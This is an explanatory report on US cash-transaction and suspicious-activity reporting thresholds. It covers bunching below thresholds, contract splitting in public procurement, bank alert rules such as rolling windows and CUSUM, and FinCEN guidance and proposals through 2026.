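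The model is too simple, because it predicts that investigators would open about 6 percent of reports with six names, and they opened only 4.3 percent of those with six to 50 parties. But it does explain how a report could be opened often without being especially useful. Some officials told GAO that reports with many parties tend to produce false positives in searches.

In February 2020, FinCEN issued a ruling on how to report transactions by businesses that trade under several names. It suspended the ruling in April, during the pandemic, but let institutions that had already changed their systems keep following it. Banks could therefore file two different, equally acceptable kinds of report on the same business.

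GAO recommended in December 2024 that FinCEN simplify and clarify the aggregation requirements, and FinCEN agreed. Congress had already ordered a review of them, due in January 2022, but the Treasury had not finished it by July 2024. FinCEN proposed revising banks' anti-money-laundering programmes in April 2026, but the proposal does not cover CTR requirements, according to Mondaq's *FinCEN’s Revisions To AML/CFT Program* (2026). In August 2026 the regulation still had its one-day window and knowledge condition.

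### Linked transactions outside the United States

Other countries often use a looser test, based on whether transactions are linked. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets international standards against money laundering, recommends that countries consider a system for reporting large cash transactions but, as GAO points out, does not specify a threshold. Its standards do call for an identity check on occasional customers, who have no continuing relationship with the institution, when a transaction exceeds 15,000 dollars or euros. This threshold applies to a single transaction or to the total of several that appear to be linked.

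The UK's Money Laundering Regulations of 2017 adopted the same approach, originally with a general threshold of 15,000 euros. The European Union's Regulation 2024/1624, which applies from 10 July 2027, lowers the general threshold to 10,000 euros. It defines linked transactions as two or more with an identical or similar origin, destination and purpose, or other relevant characteristics, over a specific period. The Regulation does not fix the length of that period. It leaves the criteria for identifying linked transactions to technical standards, which the EU's new Anti-Money Laundering Authority must draft.

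If an occasional customer exchanges 6,000 euros on Monday and another 6,000 on Thursday for the same purpose, the EU definition could treat the exchanges as one transaction of 12,000 euros, whereas a rule like the American one would total each day separately. The EU test is harder to evade by waiting a day, but it is also harder to apply. A computer can add up a day's deposits without knowing what they were for, but somebody has to decide what makes two purposes similar and how many days apart is too many. Detailed technical standards would make institutions' decisions more consistent, though setting a fixed period would bring back some of the weakness of the American window.

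A US bank sends a report to the government when a customer's transactions reach the threshold, while an institution applying the European linked-transaction test has to find out more about the customer. The European approach therefore leaves more to the institution's judgement and gives investigators fewer routine reports to search.

### Aggregated reports in criminal investigations

The best recent evidence that the American rule helps investigators comes from the IRS's criminal investigation division. In 66.8 percent of the investigations it opened in fiscal year 2025, the primary subject had a CTR (IRS, 2026). In 89.1 percent of those, the primary subject had at least one aggregated CTR, which the agency describes as a report on several cash transactions that total more than $10,000 in a business day. So the primary subject had an aggregated CTR in about 60 percent of all the investigations.

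This high proportion means that the rule regularly produces records about people whom the IRS later investigates. It does not show that an aggregated CTR is a sign of crime, because the IRS does not give the same percentage for people and businesses that have CTRs but are not under investigation. If that percentage were 30, aggregated CTRs would be about three times as common among the subjects of investigations, but if it were 85, the difference would be negligible.

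The second possibility is plausible. A restaurant that deposits its lunch and dinner takings separately can generate aggregated reports all year. The IRS also counted subjects with *at least one* aggregated report, and the chance of having at least one rises quickly with the number of reports. Suppose that each CTR independently has a one-in-five chance of being aggregated. The probability that a business with ten CTRs has at least one aggregated report is then 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 percent. So a figure like the IRS's could arise even if its subjects handled a lot of cash but had no unusual tendency to split their deposits.

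A fair comparison would match the subjects of investigations with other customers in the same line of business who had a similar number of CTRs. It would also have to account for how investigations begin. The IRS says 11.7 percent of investigations came directly from a filing under the Bank Secrecy Act, the law that requires both CTRs and SARs. Some subjects may therefore be under investigation partly because they had an aggregated report, which would raise the percentage of subjects with such reports even if the reports were poor evidence of crime.

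Guy Ficco, the head of the division, said when presenting the figures that criminals structure transactions to avoid detection. The announcement defends the current CTR threshold, which the division opposes raising. But an aggregated CTR means that the bank added the transactions together and reported them. Some of the customers may have tried and failed to avoid the report, but others made several deposits for ordinary reasons, and the IRS figures do not separate the two groups.

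## Bunching below a threshold and the effect of moving it

An investigator often can't tell from one customer's cash deposits whether the customer kept them under $10,000 on purpose. But if banks across a city receive many more deposits of around $9,600 than of around $8,600, some people are probably avoiding the threshold. Economists call this bunching, meaning that more items fall just below a threshold than would in a smooth distribution.

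### Estimating the excess

To measure bunching, an analyst sorts the deposits into bands by amount and counts each band. She sets aside the bands next to the threshold, where people may have changed their behaviour, and fits a smooth curve to the other counts. The curve gives her a prediction for the bands she set aside. Her estimate is then

excess = observed count just below the threshold − predicted count.

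The table shows invented figures for one city's cash deposits in a month. Away from the $10,000 threshold, each band has 10 percent fewer deposits than the band before it. The analyst assumes that without the threshold, the same decline would continue through $10,000.

| Size of deposit | Observed | Predicted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6,001 to $7,000 | 900 | 900 | 0 |
| $7,001 to $8,000 | 810 | 810 | 0 |
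| $8,001 to $9,000 | 729 | 729 | 0 |
| $9,001 to $10,000 | 956 | 656 | +300 |
| $10,001 to $11,000 | 490 | 590 | −100 |
| $11,001 to $12,000 | 531 | 531 | 0 |
| $12,001 to $13,000 | 478 | 478 | 0 |

The excess is 300 deposits, or 46 percent more than predicted. Just above the threshold, there are 100 fewer deposits than predicted. Real counts would scatter around the curve, but chance could hardly explain an excess this large. If customers act independently, a predicted count of 656 typically varies by about its square root, 26.

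The same pattern would mean little at a small branch. If the branch had a hundredth of the city's deposits, the analyst would predict between six and seven deposits a month in the band below $10,000 and might find ten. Chance alone would produce ten or more in about one month in eight.

The prediction of what people would have done without the threshold is the weakest part of the method, because nobody can observe it. A common problem is that people like round numbers. Banks report only cash totals above $10,000, so a deposit of exactly $10,000 falls in the band below the threshold, and a smooth curve would count deposits made at that amount only because it is round as part of the excess. The analyst can check how many deposits pile up at other round sums, such as $8,000. It is better to find similar people who face no threshold at that amount and use their behaviour as the prediction.

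### Who split, and why

Even a perfect prediction would not show who was responsible. In the example, 656 of the 956 deposits just below $10,000 would have been made anyway, so an investigator who questioned everyone in the band would spend more than two-thirds of his time on deposits that had nothing to do with the threshold.

The excess of deposits just below the threshold also doesn't show why people made them. A shop that deposits its cash before it exceeds a $10,000 insurance limit adds to the excess, just as a drug dealer avoiding a report does. Some people may also trim a sum without splitting it. A customer with $10,400 might deposit $9,900 and keep $500 at home, which moves one deposit from just above the threshold to just below it. Someone who splits $95,000 into ten deposits adds ten to the excess but removes only one from a much higher band, where its absence would be hard to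 detect.

The invented figures therefore fit several explanations. A hundred customers might have trimmed their deposits, while the other 200 deposits came either from twenty customers who each split $95,000 into ten parts or from shops with insurance limits. The count also misses some splitting, because a person who divides $12,000 into two deposits of $6,000 adds nothing to the band just below $10,000. The amount of splitting could thus be larger or smaller than the excess.

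Measuring bunching in cash deposits also requires counts on both sides of $10,000. A researcher with only currency transaction reports (CTRs) might find a gap above the threshold but could not measure the excess below it, because ordinary smaller deposits appear only in the banks' own ledgers. The Treasury inspector general's seizure files include many deposits of $9,000 to $10,000, but they can't substitute for the ledgers because agents had selected those customers for suspected structuring.

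### Public contracts just below a threshold

Public contracts are easier to study, because many governments record the value of contracts both above and below a threshold. Governments commonly require more open competition for larger contracts, so an official who wants to avoid competition has a reason to keep a contract small.

Palguta's *Nonlinear Incentive Schemes and Corruption in Public Procurement* examines Czech contracts from 2005 to 2010. It fits curves to the contract values that officials estimated in advance and compares the concentration of contracts on either side of the legal thresholds. It finds an excess of contracts just below the thresholds, where officials could use less transparent procedures and restrict who could compete.

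A Czech reform let public bodies choose in advance which firms could compete for contracts below newly created thresholds. Palguta and Pertold (2017), in *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts*, found bunching just below the new thresholds in construction and services, and less in goods. New thresholds provide good evidence because officials had no reason to favour those values before the reform. The difference between types of contract is also plausible, because officials have more freedom when estimating the cost of a building than the price of a standard product.

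Neither result separates splitting from underestimating. Ivars and Olave Cruz (2025), in *Contract Shifting vs. Contract Splitting in Public Procurement*, tried to separate the two using about 120,000 Colombian government contracts from 2018 to March 2024. All went to auction, and the type of auction depended on the contract's estimated value. Below a lower threshold, the cheapest bid won. Above it, officials also had to score the bids on quality, and above an upper threshold they had to open the scored auction to every bidder. The officials making the purchase also estimated its value.

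Colombian thresholds depend on an agency's annual budget. In 2019 the lower threshold was about $7,112 for agencies with budgets under $30.84 million and $11,430 for the next group up. Agencies just above the $30.84 million cutoff were much like those just below it, but had no reason to keep contracts under $7,112. The researchers could therefore use the larger agencies' contracts, instead of a fitted curve, to predict what the smaller agencies' contracts would look like without the $7,112 threshold. This also accounts for any preference for round numbers, which should be the same in both groups.

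In Colombia, an official who expects a purchase to cost $7,250 can legally lower the estimate to $6,900 or illegally split the purchase into two contracts of $4,000. Lowering the estimate moves one contract below the threshold, while splitting also increases the total number of contracts. Around the lower threshold, the excess of contracts below was 60 percent and the gap above was 57 percent, both measured against the comparison group's contracts. Because the two figures are close, they suggest that most officials had lowered estimates rather than split purchases.

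Around the upper threshold, the excess was only 27 percent and the gap was 48 percent. Ivars and Olave Cruz think some officials gave up purchases they could not bring under the threshold. But they found signs of splitting among the comparison agencies, which makes the prediction less reliable at this threshold.

The researchers then searched for split contracts directly, flagging contracts of the same type that one agency had offered within seven days of each other, with similar durations and with values within 30 percent. The flagged contracts showed no clear spike at the upper threshold, even though the researchers suspect that splitting is the main form of avoidance there. The search would miss an official who used unequal parts or waited a few months, so it remains unclear whether they are right. The study is an unfinished draft, and the researchers still plan to repeat the analysis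 at amounts where no threshold exists, to check that the method doesn't find bunching there too.

More reassuringly, the study found that officials near the lower threshold avoided the stricter auction almost twice as often in the last quarter of the year as in the second or third, which suggests that they were hurrying to spend their budgets. The avoidance had no clear effect on the number of bidders or on how often the same firm won. Some studies in other countries have linked such avoidance to better prices, and others to favouritism. Bunching below a tender threshold is therefore good evidence that officials avoid a procedure, but researchers need other data to show that the public lost anything.

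The micro-purchase threshold for US agencies creates the same incentive. Below it, an official can usually buy without seeking competing offers, often with a government purchase card. An official who wants $18,000 of furniture might make two purchases of $9,000 to stay under the limit. An auditor could look for this by grouping one cardholder's purchases from one supplier over a few days, much as the Colombian researchers did. In July 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to raise the limit to $25,000, according to FedScoop's *Bill to modernize federal procurement passes House after stalling last Congress*. One of the bill's sponsors argued that contracting staff could then concentrate on larger and riskier purchases. Under the higher limit, an official would not need to split the $18,000 purchase but would still have a reason to split one of $40,000.

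### What a higher cash threshold would remove

The main argument for raising the CTR threshold is that it would reduce the number of reports. GAO calculated that a threshold of $20,000 would have cut the number filed in fiscal year 2023 by 65 percent. Adjusting the original $10,000 threshold for inflation, to about $72,880 in 2023, would have cut the number by at least 90 percent in every year since 2014.

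Most of these reports appear to go unused. Law enforcement opened 5.4 percent of ten years' CTRs through FinCEN's portal, and less than 3 percent of them in 2023 even when GAO included agencies' internal systems. These figures may overstate use, because the IRS system records a CTR as opened whenever an investigator loads a page that includes it, and portal users can download up to 5,000 reports at once without reading any. They may also understate use, because a user can read the main details in a list of search results without leaving a record.

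Investigators opened few of the CTRs filed over the ten years, but raising the threshold to $20,000 would have removed unused reports only slightly better than discarding reports at random. It would have removed the 107 million reports for $10,000 to $20,000, which were 64 percent of the total. Investigators opened 5.0 percent of these through the portal, or about 5.3 million, which is 59 percent of the roughly 9 million reports they opened in all.

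The type of customer might be a better guide than the amount to which reports law enforcement will use. In 2023, law enforcement opened 1.5 percent of the ten years' CTRs involving petrol stations and 1.6 percent of those involving restaurants and bars, compared with 2.3 percent overall. Officials at the IRS's criminal investigation division, the Secret Service and Homeland Security Investigations told GAO they would support exempting more cash businesses that banks consider low-risk. Banks can already exempt some customers, but several large and regional banks said they rarely do, because an exemption takes more time and carries more legal risk than filing the reports.

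In GAO's survey of law enforcement agencies, an estimated 76 percent thought a higher threshold for currency transaction reports (CTRs) would harm their ability to fight crime. Yet 90 percent said they could have used suspicious activity reports (SARs) if CTRs had been unavailable, and 64 percent said SARs would have been about as efficient. However, a higher threshold would also reduce the number of SARs, so they might not make up for the lost CTRs. In 2023, institutions filed more than 500,000 SARs about structuring that involved transactions below $10,000. If the threshold were $20,000, a criminal with $15,000 could deposit it all at once, and the bank might have no reason to file either report. Officials at Homeland Security Investigations also said a higher threshold could make it harder to prove that a suspect knew about the threshold.

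The IRS's criminal investigation division makes the most detailed case for keeping the threshold at $10,000. In February 2026 the IRS said that the median amounts on CTRs used in the division's investigations were between $12,000 and $12,543. In nearly half of the investigations the division opened in fiscal year 2025, the primary subject had a CTR for less than $20,000.

The medians are weaker evidence than they appear. Since about two-thirds of all CTRs are for $20,000 or less, investigators would mostly be using small ones even if they chose reports at random. The other figure shows more directly what investigators could lose under a higher threshold, but it is an upper limit on the number of subjects who would have no CTR left. A suspect with one report for $12,000 may have another for $40,000, which investigators would still receive. The division has told GAO that from 2020 to 2022,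 only about 35 of its cases a year began with a CTR. Investigators mostly use CTRs to add details, such as a bank account they didn't know about, to cases they already have.

These figures support cutting the number of reports more strongly than they support raising the threshold. A bank's cost depends on how many reports it files, whatever the amounts involved, so exempting well-known restaurants and petrol stations could save money while keeping the small-value reports that investigators use.

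### Lower thresholds on the southwest border

FinCEN has also tried a much lower threshold. The Bank Secrecy Act allows it to issue geographic targeting orders, which impose extra reporting duties in an area for up to 180 days at a time. In March 2025 it ordered check cashers, money transmitters and similar businesses in 30 ZIP codes in Texas and California to report cash transactions of more than $200. More than a million people lived in these ZIP codes.

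One of the businesses was Novedades y Servicios, a small San Diego shop where customers cash paychecks and send money to relatives. About 99 percent of its monthly transactions were above $200, according to National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Blocks FinCEN’s Border Geographic Targeting Order* (2026), so a threshold at that level excludes almost none of them. The owner, Esperanza Gomez Escobar, estimated that the reports would take about 15 to 17 extra hours a day.

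She sued, and a federal court blocked enforcement in May 2025. Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Affirms Injunction Against FinCEN Border GTO* (2026) describes the appeal, which the government lost in July 2026. The judges thought FinCEN had probably issued a general rule in the form of an order, because the order covered every such business in the area and relied on general facts about drug cartels, and that FinCEN should therefore have published a proposal and invited comments. They also thought it had probably failed to consider the cost to businesses. The government's only evidence that FinCEN had considered this cost was an undated, heavily redacted draft memo. One judge dissented because he thought the shop had not sufficiently proved that the order would cause it irreparable harm.

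During the one week that the order was in force, Escobar lost 50 to 60 percent of the customers to whom she explained it. A competitor that the order did not cover was five minutes' drive away, and some listed ZIP codes were surrounded by unlisted ones. A basic weakness of a local threshold is that customers can avoid it by going elsewhere, without dividing their money. Those who do so may only want to avoid paperwork, so honest businesses can lose customers while the government learns little about where the cash has gone.

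The appeals court did not decide whether such reports help to catch cartels. Its ruling was preliminary and protects only businesses in the Southern District of California. By then, FinCEN had raised the reporting threshold to $1,000 in later orders, which exempt businesses protected by injunctions.

The order that FinCEN renewed in September 2026 covers parts of five Texas counties and three in New Mexico (National Law Review, 2026). Unlike the previous order, it does not include areas in California or Arizona. The judges' reasoning could apply to the renewed order, which also covers a whole category of businesses, but courts in Texas and New Mexico are outside the Ninth Circuit and do not have to follow the decision. FinCEN encourages businesses to file a SAR voluntarily when a customer seems to be structuring transactions to stay below $1,000.

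The border reports could help with one difficulty in measuring bunching, because they cover cash transactions from $1,000 to $10,000 and ordinary CTRs cover those above. FinCEN could use both to count transactions on either side of $10,000 and look for an excess below it. The result would apply only to these businesses and areas, and some customers might already have changed their behaviour because of the order.

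### Proposals to change the national rules

While FinCEN has lowered the threshold along the border, many members of Congress want to raise it nationwide. In a June 2026 letter, the House Financial Services Committee (2026) criticised FinCEN for leaving the thresholds out of its proposed reform of banks' anti-money-laundering programmes. According to the letter, about 21.5 million CTRs were filed in 2025. The letter also claimed that GAO had recommended adjusting the threshold, but GAO had recommended only that FinCEN reduce the number of unused reports, and gave a higher threshold and wider exemptions as two possible ways to do it.

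The U.S. *Financial Reporting Threshold Modernization Act* (2026), a bill that a House committee sent to the full House in March, would raise the CTR threshold to $30,000 within 180 days of becoming law. The Treasury would then adjust it for inflation every five years. By GAO's figures, the increase would remove more than 65 percent of reports. The new threshold would still be lower in real terms than the original, since $30,000 in 2023 was worth about $4,100 in 1972 dollars.

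The bill would also raise the $5,000 threshold for SARs to $10,000. This should have little effect on reports of structuring, because anyone who splits money to avoid a $30,000 report must have more than $30,000. But banks would no longer have to report other suspicious transactions between $5,000 and $10,000, so investigators would lose some small SARs as well as small CTRs.

Raising the reporting threshold nationally from $10,000 to $30,000 would test why people keep deposits below $10,000. If they do it to avoid the report, the excess of deposits below that amount should disappear and a smaller one should form below $30,000, since fewer people have that much cash. Any excess that remained below $10,000 would suggest other causes, namely insurance limits, round numbers or old habits. Banks could run this test only if they kept comparable records from before the change.

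The Treasury has become more open to raising the reporting thresholds. *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties* (Roland, 2026) reported in July that FinCEN's director, Andrea Gacki, had said senior Treasury officials might act to raise them. *Bessent Teases Higher AML Reporting Thresholds For Banks* (Hill, 2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House panel on 15 September that the administration was moving toward looser reporting requirements for banks.

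In November 2026, FinCEN also abandoned a plan to lower a different threshold. Financial institutions must keep records of transfers of $3,000 or more and pass certain information to the next institution that handles the money. In 2020, FinCEN and the Federal Reserve proposed lowering the recordkeeping threshold to $250 for transfers that begin or end outside the United States, and FinCEN proposed the same change to the threshold for passing on information. The withdrawal took effect on 9 November and left both thresholds at $3,000, according to EconoTimes' *FinCEN and Fed Withdraw $250 Cross-Border Transfer Proposal* (2026).

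FinCEN had argued that criminals were increasingly using smaller transactions, according to The Block's *US Treasury walks back crypto surveillance 'travel rule' proposal* (2026). It walked back the proposal without retracting that argument, citing the proposal's age, changes in the cryptocurrency industry and the value of more public comment. In some of the nearly 3,000 comments it had received, commenters warned that a $250 threshold would push people who send money abroad toward services with less oversight.

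## Alerts on repeated small transactions inside one bank

Some customers will stay below the reporting threshold day after day, wherever the Treasury or Congress sets it. A bank is required to add together only cash transactions from the same business day, so it has to look further back in its records to notice these customers. Banks commonly use software that searches the records for patterns and raises alerts, each prompting an employee to review a customer. An alert is a reason to consider filing a suspicious activity report (SAR), but many alerts never lead to one.

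### From deposits to a report

Suppose Carla owns a phone repair shop and deposits $9,400 in cash on Monday, $9,700 on Wednesday and $9,300 on Friday. No day's total exceeds $10,000, so the bank doesn't file a currency transaction report (CTR). On Friday night the bank's software adds up each customer's cash deposits for the week and finds that Carla deposited $28,400 in three parts. This matches one of the bank's rules, so the software puts an alert in an analyst's queue.

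The analyst looks through the account's history for an explanation. If the shop has deposited similar sums every week for three years, and sometimes more than $10,000 in a day, Carla probably isn't avoiding reports and the analyst can close the case. But if the shop used to deposit $2,000 a week, and a teller remembers Carla taking back $600 when he mentioned a form, the bank has reason to suspect structuring. Because the deposits also total more than $5,000, it must file a SAR.

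The analyst can also have someone ask Carla. A bank may not tell a customer about a SAR, but in September 2026 FinCEN and the banking regulators confirmed that staff may ask about the purpose of a transaction or the source of the money, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). If Carla says her insurance doesn't cover more than $10,000 in the shop, the bank can ask to see the policy.

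The bank generally has 30 days to file a SAR after it first detects facts that may justify one. FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025) allows another 30 days if the bank hasn't identified a suspect, but that extension doesn't apply here because the account is in Carla's name.

### Adding up over a rolling window

The software flagged Carla with a rolling-window rule, which adds up a customer's recent deposits and repeats the sum every day. Let xₜ be the customer's total cash deposits on day t. The software takes the last w days and keeps only those on which the customer deposited some cash but no more than a threshold T. It then calculates

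Rₜ = the sum of x over those days,

Nₜ = the number of those days,

and raises an alert if Rₜ > A and Nₜ ≥ m. The bank chooses the limit A and the minimum count m.

Carla's bank uses hypothetical settings of w = 5 business days, T = $10,000, A = $18,000 and m = 3. By Wednesday she has deposited $19,100, which exceeds A, but she has made only two deposits, fewer than m. Her third deposit, on Friday, meets both conditions. The minimum count avoids an alert on a customer who sells a car and a motorbike in the same week.

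If she had made the same three deposits a week apart, no five-day window would have contained more than one. A window of 20 business days, about a month, would have contained all three. But the longer window would also flag a corner shop that deposits $1,000 every business day, because the shop's total would be $20,000 over twenty days, compared with $5,000 over five.

The bank could raise the limit in proportion to the window, to $72,000 over 20 days. This would spare the corner shop, but Carla's $28,400 would no longer trigger an alert, even if she deposited it all in one week. Using a short window and a long one together would catch more kinds of splitting, though each extra rule adds false positives (alerts on innocent activity).

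### The cumulative-sum method

Another way to catch slow splitting is to keep a running total of how far a customer's deposits exceed their usual level. Statisticians developed this method, called the cumulative sum or CUSUM, in the 1950s to detect small, lasting changes in the quality of factory goods. The running total on day t is

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k).

The running total S starts at zero. Each day the software adds the new deposit to S and subtracts an allowance k, which the bank sets a little above the customer's usual daily deposit. If the result is negative, the software resets S to zero. The software raises an alert when S exceeds a limit h.

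In this invented example, a bakery usually deposits about $1,500 a day, and the bank sets k = $2,000 and h = $8,000. From day 5, the owner mixes someone else's cash with the takings. The last column shows the total that Carla's rule would use.

| Day | Deposit | Calculation of S | S | Five-day total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000 | 0 + 1,000 − 2,000, raised to 0 | $0 | $1,000 |
| 2 | $2,000 | 0 + 2,000 − 2,000 | $0 | $3,000 |
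| 3 | $1,000 | 0 + 1,000 − 2,000, raised to 0 | $0 | $4,000 |
| 4 | $2,000 | 0 + 2,000 − 2,000 | $0 | $6,000 |
| 5 | $4,000 | 0 + 4,000 − 2,000 | $2,000 | $10,000 |
| 6 | $4,000 | 2,000 + 4,000 − 2,000 | $4,000 | $13,000 |
| 7 | $1,000 | 4,000 + 1,000 − 2,000 | $3,000 | $12,000 |
| 8 | $4,000 | 3,000 + 4,000 − 2,000 | $5,000 | $15,000 |
| 9 | $4,000 | 5,000 + 4,000 − 2,000 | $7,000 | $17,000 |
| 10 | $4,000 | 7,000 + 4,000 − 2,000 | $9,000 | $17,000 |

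On day 10, S passes $8,000 and the software raises an alert. The five-day total never reaches $18,000, so the rolling-window rule misses the bakery.

This doesn't prove that the cumulative sum is faster, because with a limit of $16,000, the rolling-window rule would have flagged the bakery on day 9. To compare the methods fairly, a bank would have to adjust both until they produced the same number of false positives, then see which caught more structuring.

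The cumulative sum has a clearer advantage when the increase is small and lasting. If the bakery's deposits rose to a steady $3,000 a day, its five-day total would level off at $15,000, below both limits, but S would grow by $1,000 a day and pass $8,000 on the ninth day. In general, the wait for an alert is roughly h divided by the average deposit's excess over k.

The reset to zero prevents a period of low deposits from offsetting later, higher ones. Without it, S would fall to −$20,000 if the bakery closed for ten business days, and the owner could then deposit $28,000 more than the allowance before the software raised an alert.

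The main drawback is that legitimate business growth looks the same as structuring. A bakery that starts taking in $3,000 a day after winning a contract to supply a hotel also triggers an alert on the ninth day. The bank has to set k separately for each customer, which is difficult for a new customer with no history. Although the method has no fixed window, k is still a kind of threshold, because extra cash that doesn't raise a customer's average deposit above k will usually go unnoticed.

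### Why most alerts are wrong

Even an accurate rule will mostly flag innocent people if few customers are structuring. In an invented example, a bank has 1,000,000 customers, of whom 1,000 are structuring. Its rule catches 90 percent of those 1,000 and wrongly flags 2 percent of everyone else.

| | Customers | Alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structuring | 1,000 | 900 | 100 |
| Not structuring | 999,000 | 19,980 | 979,020 |
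| Total | 1,000,000 | 20,880 | 979,120 |

Only 900 of the 20,880 alerts, about 4 percent, are correct. Innocent customers outnumber those who are structuring by 999 to one, so even a small percentage of them is a large number of people. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem, because the result depends heavily on how common structuring is. If each alert takes an hour to review, the bank needs about twelve full-time analysts, who will spend most of their time on innocent customers.

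Catching all 1,000 guilty customers would raise the share of correct alerts only from 4.3 to 4.8 percent. Halving the rate of wrong flags to 1 percent would instead raise it to 8.3 percent. For half of the alerts to be correct, the rule could wrongly flag no more than about one innocent customer in 1,100.

After the analysts' review, a SAR is more likely than an alert to be about a customer who is structuring. Suppose the analysts file SARs on 850 of the 900 customers who are structuring and on 5 percent of the innocent ones, which adds 999. Of the 1,849 SARs, 46 percent are about customers who were structuring. The bank has reported 9 percent of its alerts, although only 4 percent of the alerts were about such customers. A bank's alert-to-report rate is therefore a poor measure of how accurate its alerts are, because it also depends on how readily analysts file.

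In the American Banker opinion article *Long-awaited Bank Secrecy Act reform may finally be on the way*, Stipano complains that banks spend their limited resources chasing large numbers of false positives. The arithmetic makes this plausible, but FinCEN's annual figures can't confirm it because they count filed reports, not the alerts behind them.

### SAR volumes and defensive filing

Institutions filed 4.7 million SARs in fiscal year 2024, or 12,870 a day (FinCEN, *Year in Review for FY 2024*, 2025). Banks and other depository institutions filed 2.6 million of these (ABA Banking Journal, *FinCEN releases figures on BSA filings*, 2025). The ten institutions that filed the most accounted for about 45 percent of the total, an average of nearly 580 a day each. Annual filings rose steadily from 4.3 million in 2022 to 4.8 million in 2025 (FinCEN, *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025*, 2026).

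Structuring is one of the most common reasons for filing a SAR. FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2023* (2024) lists about 1.3 million filings for structuring that year, out of 4.6 million SARs, though a SAR can give several reasons. Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026) lists "transactions below the CTR threshold" as the third most common category for banks and credit unions in calendar year 2025.

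Some of these reports may be defensive, meaning that the bank files mainly to protect itself from criticism. Let f be the cost of filing a SAR, L the cost to the bank if an examiner later decides that it should have filed one, and p the chance of that happening. A bank that considers only its own costs will file whenever

p × L > f.

If filing costs $200 and a missed report could cost $2 million, it pays to file when p is greater than one in 10,000, so the bank may file even when it thinks the customer is almost certainly innocent. The formula leaves out the cost of investigators' time searching through the extra reports, because the bank doesn't pay for it.

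Banks have reason to think L is large. FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in civil penalties in fiscal year 2025 in just three cases, including one against TD Bank. In August 2026 it fined UBS Financial Services $125 million for willful violations of the Bank Secrecy Act, its second action against the firm. One missed SAR is very unlikely to lead to a penalty like these, but a compliance officer may not want to take the risk.

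The growth in SARs is weak evidence of defensive filing by itself, because crime and detection also change. Check fraud was the top SAR category for banks and credit unions in each year from 2022 to 2024, and banks have their own reasons to pursue fraud. Reports on deposits just below $10,000 are more likely to be defensive, because software can easily find these deposits but the bank often can't tell why the customer made them.

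### The October 2025 guidance

On 9 October 2025, FinCEN and four banking regulators wrote that the "mere presence" of transactions at or near $10,000 does not require a SAR. For a SAR to be required, the bank must also have at least a reason to suspect that the customer meant to evade a report. Carla's three deposits of more than $9,000 in one week would not be enough, but the teller's memory of her taking back some of the cash would probably make a SAR necessary.

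The guidance also removed two tasks that many banks treated as compulsory. FinCEN had suggested in 2000 that banks report continuing suspicious activity at least every 90 days, and banks came to believe that they had to review the customer again after each SAR. The regulators explained that a bank doesn't need a separate review if its ordinary monitoring is reasonably designed to catch such activity. They also confirmed that a bank doesn't have to document a decision not to file a SAR. If it chooses to, a short statement is usually enough.

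The guidance did not change the law, and Davis Polk's *FinCEN and Banking Agencies Release Updated SAR Guidance* describes its answer on structuring as a restatement of the existing legal standard. Banks may still use automated monitoring, so a rule like the one that flagged Carla can keep producing alerts. The guidance concerns what happens after an alert, when a nervous bank might have filed a SAR because of the amounts alone.

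John K. Hurley, the Treasury's under secretary for terrorism and financial intelligence, had argued for this a month earlier. He called it "a foolish waste of time" for banks to send structuring data on businesses they know are legitimate. He also said that excessive SARs can lead a bank to drop honest customers (AML Intelligence, 2025). In the announcement of the guidance, he said that SARs should give law enforcement useful information and not overwhelm the system "with noise" (FinCEN, 2025).

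Hurley's argument is strongest for a customer the bank knows well. If a restaurant has deposited about $9,000 every Monday for ten years, investigators learn almost nothing from another report on it, and the bank could spend the hour it takes to write that report on a customer whose activity is harder to explain.

A bank that waits for evidence of purpose may report some criminals later, or never, because deposits just under $10,000 may be the first sign of a scheme. According to FinCEN, about one in ten of the investigations that the IRS's criminal division opened in fiscal year 2025 began with a SAR. But these SARs covered all kinds of suspicion, including fraud, and the figures don't show how many described only a series of deposits near the threshold. The number of leads at risk is probably much smaller than the total number that came from SARs.

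A weak report can also become useful when another bank files one on the same person. In the invented example, an alert raises the chance that a customer is structuring from 0.1 percent to 4.3 percent. If a second bank's equally accurate rule independently flags the same customer, the chance rises to 67 percent. Under a stricter reading of the guidance, both banks might have decided not to file, leaving FinCEN with no reports to combine.

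The 67 percent figure is too high for many real customers because the two alerts would not be independent. A restaurant owner who uses two banks could trigger both rules for the same innocent reason. The example supports early reports on customers whose deposits the bank can't explain much more strongly than repeated reports on a restaurant it has known for years. The guidance lets banks make this distinction, since they can file whenever they have reason to suspect evasion, but a bank eager to cut costs could also use the guidance to close difficult cases quickly.

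Dropping the written explanation could make this harder to notice. Suppose an analyst closes Carla's first alert without a note and a colleague receives another six months later. The colleague won't know whether anyone saw the insurance policy or just assumed she had one. A sentence or two would be enough, and banks would be sensible to keep writing them.

It is too early to tell from the annual figures whether the guidance has reduced filing. The 4.8 million SARs filed in fiscal year 2025 all came before the guidance, which regulators issued nine days after that year ended. Fiscal year 2026 would be the first with nearly a full year under the guidance. Even if structuring reports fell, the figures would not show whether banks had stopped sending useless reports or had missed more criminals.

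### The April 2026 proposal

The October guidance set out what banks need not report, but it did little to reduce the penalty they fear for misjudging a case. FinCEN took up this problem in April 2026 with a proposed rule, *Anti-Money Laundering and Countering the Financing of Terrorism Programs* (2026). The proposal covers the programmes that institutions must run to detect and report money laundering, including the monitoring that produces alerts.

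FinCEN would judge these programmes on whether an institution has established a reasonably designed one and maintains it by carrying it out "in all material respects", according to National Law Review. The institution would have to give more attention to higher-risk customers than to lower-risk ones. FinCEN also acknowledged that no institution can detect and report every potentially illicit transaction. In the base-rate example, even a rule that catches 90 percent misses 100 people.

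According to the law firm Pillsbury, a bank with an established programme would face significant supervisory action only if its failures in carrying out the programme were significant or systemic. Banking regulators would also have to give FinCEN 30 days' notice before taking such action. This would lower L in the formula for defensive filing when a mistake was isolated, so the bank would have less reason to file on customers it believed were innocent. It could also make a bank slower to fix a weak alert rule, if it expected examiners to treat the missed cases as isolated. Much would depend on when examiners considered a series of missed reports systemic.

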